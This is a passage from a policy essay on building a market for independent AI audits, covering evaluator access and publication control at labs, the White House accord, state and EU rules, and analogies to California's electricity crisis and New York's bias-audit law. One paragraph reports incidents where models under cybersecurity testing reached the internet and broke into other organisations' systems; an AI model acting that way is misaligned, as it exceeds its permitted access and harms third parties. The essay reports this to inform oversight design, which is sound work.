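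METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. This is direct evidence that even a nonprofit with a strong reputation feels pressure to keep a developer cooperative.

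Developers also decide which evaluators get paid work. Some evaluators rely on donations instead, but Tech Policy Press describes them as unpredictable and too small to support a large field. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore stay more independent but do fewer evaluations.

Publication has caused the most open disagreement. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR (2026) stated these terms at the top of the post so that readers could take them into account.

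In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. The company reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while it built a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

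Giving developers a right to block reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, six favourable and four unfavourable. If developers block three of the unfavourable ones, 86% of the published reports are favourable, compared with 60% of all the assessments. If evaluators had announced all ten assessments beforehand, readers would know that three reports were missing.

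Charnock and colleagues suggest that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would also allow selective publication. They also recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state which redactions affect a report's conclusions.

Withholding information can have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues propose that "insufficient evidence" should count as a valid result, so that a developer can't pass an audit by hiding the part it would fail. They also want the evaluator to write a plan before testing that lists the question, the methods and the evidence needed. Today, if a developer refuses to provide evidence, the evaluator can complain, accept less or leave. Under their proposal, an arbitrator would make the final decision.

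### The labs' reasons for limits

The labs have good reasons for some secrecy. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its models and take that knowledge to a rival. The labs and evaluators have discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

If the second measure applied to whole firms as well as individuals, an evaluator could have only one large client at a time, which would make it more dependent on that client. A waiting period before an evaluator's staff can join a competing lab would protect secrets with less harm to independence. American law, for example, makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at banks they have supervised.

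Security is a second reason, because an evaluation can itself cause harm. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the incidents happened in outside parties' test environments. The company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices.

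This is a stronger argument for controlling where a test happens than for controlling what the evaluator reports. Charnock and colleagues argue that working inside a lab can even improve security, because evaluators can use company computers and don't need login details that someone could steal online.

Developers also worry about lawsuits. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI developer that volunteers for an assessment might also create evidence against itself, a risk that a rival can avoid by refusing. Suppose an assessment brings extra trust worth $15 million but has a one in five chance of uncovering a fault that would cost the developer $100 million in court. The developer expects to lose $5 million by volunteering, even if the assessment would benefit the public. A law requiring every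 developer to be assessed would remove the rival's advantage.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with four safety measures, one of which is independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the signatories have since agreed with the government. By 31 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX should each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

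Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards it will be audited against. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit.

Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire evaluators to attack its models for six months, while the other might hire an accounting firm to check a few procedures. OpenAI has said that its four embedded assessments, which differ greatly in length and access, support its commitments under the accord.

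Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm would probably benefit from the qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Her criticism is still sound. Reuters also reports that the accord does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews.

The accord might still help a market form. Six large companies now have a deadline to hire auditors. Anyone can check whether they meet it, but it is much harder to check whether the auditors are any good.

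### What the states have added

State lawmakers differ mainly in which part of the market they expect to develop on its own. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". These organizations must get their designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one. California provides a mark of quality and leaves it to customers, insurers and courts to ask for it. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

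Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law creates demand for audits and gives auditors almost 18 months to prepare, but it depends on enough good auditors existing by then.

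Illinois's law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues find that it names no agency to decide who qualifies. The main clause, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the developer to "retain" the auditor. Somebody, perhaps a court, will have to decide how an auditor can be financially independent of a company that hires it. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which requires developers to publish a framework for managing risk. Since the developer writes the framework, it may also have a large say in what the auditor checks.

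Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a small pilot in which the state can approve up to five verification organizations to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of facing a lawsuit over its AI system, and would lose $20 million if it lost the case. If verification reduces its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, it saves the company $200,000 a year on average, so the company should pay up to that much for it. A company that nobody is likely to sue has little reason to pay for verification. A lenient verifier might offer the same protection as a strict one until judges learned the difference, so a lot depends on how carefully Connecticut chooses and checks the five verifiers.

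Congress is considering proposals that would set up more of the audit market at once. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. A government centre would also develop evaluation standards. A separate draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes similar audit provisions and would override some state AI laws.

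| Measure | What the government provides | What the market must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A designation for verifiers | Customers who want it |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Standards, approved verifiers and an advantage in court | Companies that volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Customers for annual audits | Competent auditors and most of the methods |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Customers, licences and standards | Enough firms able to earn a licence |

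The Great American Act would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small verifiers might not enter the market without this protection, because a single claim could ruin them. But it would also remove one reason to be careful, leaving mainly the fear of losing a licence or reputation. Credit rating agencies had similar legal protection before 2008.

The companies are also trying to influence the federal rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A high threshold protects developers from officials who overreact, but it would also let developers decide what to do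 about most faults that an auditor might find.

Governments have also begun to help with methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Good guidance could help a state judge which evaluators are competent, but only a law or a contract can make anyone follow it.

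Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on developers and catastrophes, although many more organisations use AI than build it. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants may want an audit of the whole hiring process, and the auditor may need information that only the model's developer has.

In Michigan, the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to get data from its own algorithmic system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors complete, credible and timely data, which hampered later audits. A law that requires the user of an AI system to have it audited may therefore achieve little unless it also requires the developer to cooperate.

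### A common fund

According to Kalkar and colleagues, none of the state laws stops developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. They propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund and having a separate administrator assign and pay the verifiers. A company could object to a verifier over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

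The fund would pay verifiers for completing stages of their work, whatever they found, which avoids the problems of a bounty. The administrator would also keep a reserve to repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto its use. The plan has the main features of the Gujarat experiment. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from guaranteed funding.

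AI companies could set up a voluntary fund for evaluators without waiting for a law, and a proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for the Frontier Model Forum to start one. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, in a similar way. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, so it couldn't take the money back after a decision it disliked. But the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time. A voluntary AI fund could protect an evaluator from retaliation by one developer, but not if several stopped contributing.

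### Where reputation works

Private enforcement in older markets depended on whether news of a breach spread, the parties needed each other's future business, others could judge the breach, and cheats could easily start again. AI auditing best meets the first condition, that news spreads. There are few leading developers and few specialist evaluators, and within a day critics had compared OpenAI's November agreements with Altman's promise. A developer that breaks a public promise to evaluators will probably be found out, but it may not lose many customers.

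Future business matters more to evaluators than to developers. Evaluators could offset this disadvantage by jointly refusing any job that fell below their minimum conditions, much as diamond dealers refuse to trade with someone who hasn't paid. But a developer would need only one outsider willing to take the job, and a large consulting firm could easily do so. A joint refusal might also lead to an antitrust lawsuit, like the one doctors brought against their hiring system.

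Some breaches are easy to judge. An evaluator knows when a developer has refused it a document, and can tell the public if the contract allows. Transluce announced in advance what it would assess at OpenAI, what it expected to publish and what conditions its staff would work under, so people will notice if no report appears. If every evaluator did this, developers would find it harder to hide bad results, and no new agency would be necessary. But these announcements wouldn't help people detect careless work if the evaluator published a confident report on time.

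Reputation is also a poor way to control who enters the market. Anthropic's policy lets evaluators it already knows publish freely but requires new ones to get approval, which is understandable because it has no record to judge them by. But new firms have the fewest other clients, so they have the most to lose by displeasing a developer. New York's newer garages were also the most sensitive to competition for customers.

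Existing evaluators and lab employees often share professional networks and ideas about AI risk, according to research by Miranda Bogen and colleagues cited by Kalkar and colleagues. People who know one another can spread news of a breach quickly, but they may also overlook the same problems. An accreditor could reduce this danger by bringing in evaluators from other fields.

Until the state or federal systems for approving auditors are working, a careless AI auditor in most of the country can lose clients but holds no AI auditing licence that could be revoked.

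## Can workable rules be written before a market exists?

Lawmakers in Illinois and California have written rules for AI auditors before many exist, so they have had to guess how the market will work. Hayek's argument about local knowledge suggests that they will often guess wrong. Other governments took similar risks when they copied foreign legal codes, as did California when it opened an electricity market. New York City and the European Union have since regulated AI systems before there were enough firms and standards to check them. All of these efforts ran into trouble, though often not mainly because the designers knew too little.

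### Borrowed laws

A government can avoid some guesswork by copying rules that already work elsewhere. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested how well this works using data from 49 non-socialist countries. Ten had developed their own legal systems, and 39 had imported theirs, mostly in the 19th and early 20th centuries.

Berkowitz and colleagues call a legal import "receptive" if the country adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan, for example, first drafted codes based on French law, then adopted a civil code that was modelled mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped a rule requiring state approval for new corporations while that rule was still common in Europe, then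 brought it back at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it.

Berkowitz and colleagues measured how well the law worked by combining five ratings from 1980 to 1995, covering the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The 28 countries with unreceptive imports scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than the others, after allowing for the type of law they had copied and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries with receptive imports scored about the same as those that had written their own law.

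The written protections for shareholders and creditors hardly differed between these groups, so the gap was mainly in how the law worked in practice. Berkowitz and colleagues attribute this "transplant effect" to a lack of demand. People who don't understand what a rule is for won't use it or support the courts that enforce it, and judges get little practice in applying it.

The result held when they used newer ratings and reclassified some doubtful cases, such as Mexico and the United States. But the comparison can't show that adapting a law caused it to work better. Japan's careful study of foreign codes may reflect a capable government that would have enforced any code well. Australia and Canada count as receptive because British settlers knew English law, but the settlers also brought money, skills and political connections. The comparison also covers whole legal codes from the 19th century,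 which makes it weak evidence about a single rule on AI audits.

Still, the explanation fits two countries outside the sample. Russia imported sophisticated company law that managers ignored, while Poland revived interwar commercial laws already part of its legal tradition. A state that borrows from financial auditing to regulate AI audits would likewise be using ideas that lawyers and accountants understand, but it would still need somebody who wants a strict report.

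### California's electricity market

California's legislature passed its plan for an electricity market unanimously in 1996, and trading began in 1998. The big private utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations and then bought electricity through daily and hourly auctions.

The plan froze the retail prices that most customers paid. Its designers expected wholesale prices to stay below retail prices, so that utilities could use the difference to pay off old investments. The state also restricted long-term contracts, so utilities made most of their purchases in the auctions.

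In 2000 demand rose, dry weather reduced hydropower, and natural gas became expensive. According to the Cato Institute, wholesale electricity cost an average of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1998 and 1999, but 37.2 cents in December 2000. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) describes utilities buying power for 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and selling it for 6.5 cents. Customers had no reason to use less, because their prices hadn't changed.

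By January 2001, California's two largest utilities were effectively insolvent and some generators refused to supply them, according to NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms*. Parts of the state had blackouts. The state government began buying electricity itself and had spent about $8 billion by May.

Long-term contracts would have prevented much of the financial damage. If a utility had bought 90% of its power in advance at $55, its average cost would have been $64.50 when the auction price reached $150, just below the $65 it was charging. James Sweeney points out that the other western states had the same electricity crisis, but most of their utilities had long-term contracts and avoided a financial crisis. This contrast is the best evidence that California's rules made the crisis much worse.

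Such contracts would also have given sellers less reason to push up the price. Suppose a generator without one can produce 1,000 megawatt-hours at a cost of $50 each. If it offers them all, the auction price is $60 and it makes a profit of $10,000. If it holds back 300, buyers have to use more expensive plants, the price rises to $150, and the generator makes a profit of $70,000 on the other 700.

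Now suppose the generator has already promised to deliver 800 megawatt-hours at $60. If it holds back 300, it will have to buy 100 at $150 to keep its promise, and it will lose $2,000 instead of earning $10,000.

Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated in 2002 that spending in California's wholesale electricity market rose from about $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion a year later. They attributed 59% of the increase to sellers' power over prices. Traders also found gaps in the rules. A price cap covered electricity from inside the state but not some emergency imports, so the energy company Enron sent Californian power out of the state and sold it back as an import.

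Economists disagreed about the main cause. The Cato Institute notes that some blamed the state for deregulating too little, while others blamed the auctions or the lack of long-term contracts. *California's Electricity Crisis* (2001) argues that the plan had serious flaws from the start and did nothing to create the competing suppliers it relied on.

The designers could not have predicted the weather in 2000, but they could have let utilities buy electricity in advance, which would have limited the damage whether prices rose or fell. Politics also played a part, since private interests had influenced the design. When the retail price freeze ended early in San Diego and bills there more than doubled, the legislature capped prices again.

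Federal regulators limited wholesale electricity prices across the West in June 2001, and California signed long-term contracts, many at high prices. The state later required utilities to secure enough capacity in advance. In 2009 it opened a redesigned market with separate prices for thousands of locations and automatic limits on offers from sellers that faced too little competition.

### What electricity can teach buyers of compute

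People often compare computing power with electricity because electricity is expensive to store and GPU-hours can't be stored at all. New power stations and data centres also take years to build, so when demand is close to capacity, a seller with a fairly small market share may be able to raise the price.

The comparison has limits. An electricity grid must match supply and demand at every moment or risk a blackout, while many computing jobs can wait until the evening or move to another country. Electricity from different power stations is also interchangeable, which is not true of different chips.

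Most buyers of compute sign contracts of six months or more, which gives them the protection that California's utilities lacked. A regulator should therefore be wary of any rule that pushes those buyers into a daily market to make a price index more reliable.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 created demand for AI audits before an AI auditing profession was established. Since July 2023, employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote have needed an independent audit of it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

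The audit compares how often a tool advances people from different groups. If it advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of jobs.

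The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that gave the software's scores more weight would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

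The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

Employers had a reason to hide bad results. The fine is up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The law gave employers no protection if they published evidence against themselves.

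For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered tools at about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many audits lacked information about applicants' race or sex, which could change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 40 people who didn't give their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.6.

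Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the law puts duties on employers but software companies usually hold it. Some auditors worried that the loose rules would let a dishonest client choose favourable data.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

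The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained a new commissioner and a group of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. More staff could improve the checks on published audits, but they will have less effect on unpublished ones as long as employers can decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover their software.

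### Europe's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or controls the safety of a machine. It sets general requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, and relies on European standards bodies for the technical details. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement.

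Most developers of stand-alone systems can check their own compliance. Some others, including many makers of products that contain AI, need an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

This arrangement should suit legislators who know what they want but not how to measure it. But the standards, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) had requested by the end of April 2025, still weren't ready in November, when it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Borg Bugeja (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*, adds that official guidance and fully working national authorities were also missing. Countries should have named those authorities, including the ones that approve assessors, by August 2025.

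Missing standards can also increase the need for outside assessors. A company that sells biometric identification, such as facial recognition, can check its own system if it applies the official standards. If those standards don't exist yet, it has to find an outside assessor.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case of further delay. This would have protected companies from having to follow unfinished rules. But companies help write the standards, and some would have had a reason to work slowly until the final deadline. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates instead, listed in ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*.

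| What the Act requires | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as machinery and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), says they are more cosmetic than real and only bought Brussels time. Work on the standards has remained contentious. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

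As of early December 2026, the duties for stand-alone systems are about a year away and those for products 20 months away. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

### How designers can answer

Supporters of early design can fairly say that these were faults of particular designs. Other western states avoided California's financial crisis, and countries that adapted foreign law did about as well as those that wrote their own. But if supporters explain away every failure this way, no evidence could count against their view. They would be more convincing if they said beforehand which rules they were unsure about and what results would make them change them.

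They can also blame enforcement. The comptroller's staff spotted potential problems that the city had missed, so a competent agency could have enforced that part of Local Law 144. But the law was also flawed, because it let employers decide whether it applied to them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools it covers. More knowledge might not have helped, because some of the people influencing the law wanted it to cover less.

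Europe's delay is better evidence for Hayek's side. Officials knew they lacked the technical details and gave the job to specialists, but still misjudged how long it would take.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the AI Act mostly doesn't apply to systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless the developer changes them significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could remain outside it indefinitely. The delay therefore gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

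Waiting may not produce the missing knowledge, either. New York's auditors learned which data they needed by trying to do the audits, and researchers could find the law's gaps because some employers had published results. A flawed law can produce experience that nobody would otherwise have gained, but this helps only if somebody later uses it to improve the law.

These cases can't show how often advance design fails, because researchers are more likely to study a spectacular failure than a market that works without incident. Spectrum auctions and Poland's securities law both worked fairly well from early on.

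### Which designs people repaired

California repaired its electricity market because the failure was obvious. The utilities and the state lost billions of dollars, and economists could use auction records to estimate how far sellers had raised prices. Regulators could also change the rules for every trader at once. Even so, it took about a year to limit prices across the West, and the redesigned market didn't open until 2009.

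Europe changed its timetable before the high-risk duties began, because companies could see that they wouldn't be ready and had the means to say so. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. Lobbying can get rules fixed sooner, but it tends to fix what bothers companies first. The exemption for systems already on the market, which mainly worries people outside industry, remains.

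New York has been slower to fix its law because the people it should protect can't easily tell when it fails. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software made the decision, whether the employer needed an audit or what the audit found. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Researchers spent hundreds of hours gathering evidence that a register could have provided.

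A faulty rule for AI audits would probably go unnoticed in the same way, so legislators would have to plan in advance how to collect the evidence. They could publish a list of the companies that must have audits, keep every report in one place, and pay an outside body to repeat some of the audits after two years. Illinois has made the list easier to draw up by applying its audit law to frontier developers above a revenue threshold, which leaves less room for argument than the phrase "substantially assists".

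The EU's draft guidelines deal with part of the same problem. They treat AI in a product as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even when the maker says the AI is only there to save energy, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). For stand-alone systems such as hiring software, however, the main test is still the developer's stated purpose.

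Large mistakes in the rules for compute futures should be easier to notice, because traders would lose money within months and many of them would be professionals who know how to complain to a regulator. A provider that moved an index by a few cents might escape notice, so fixing the rules would still depend on whether the exchange had kept records of the rental prices behind the index.
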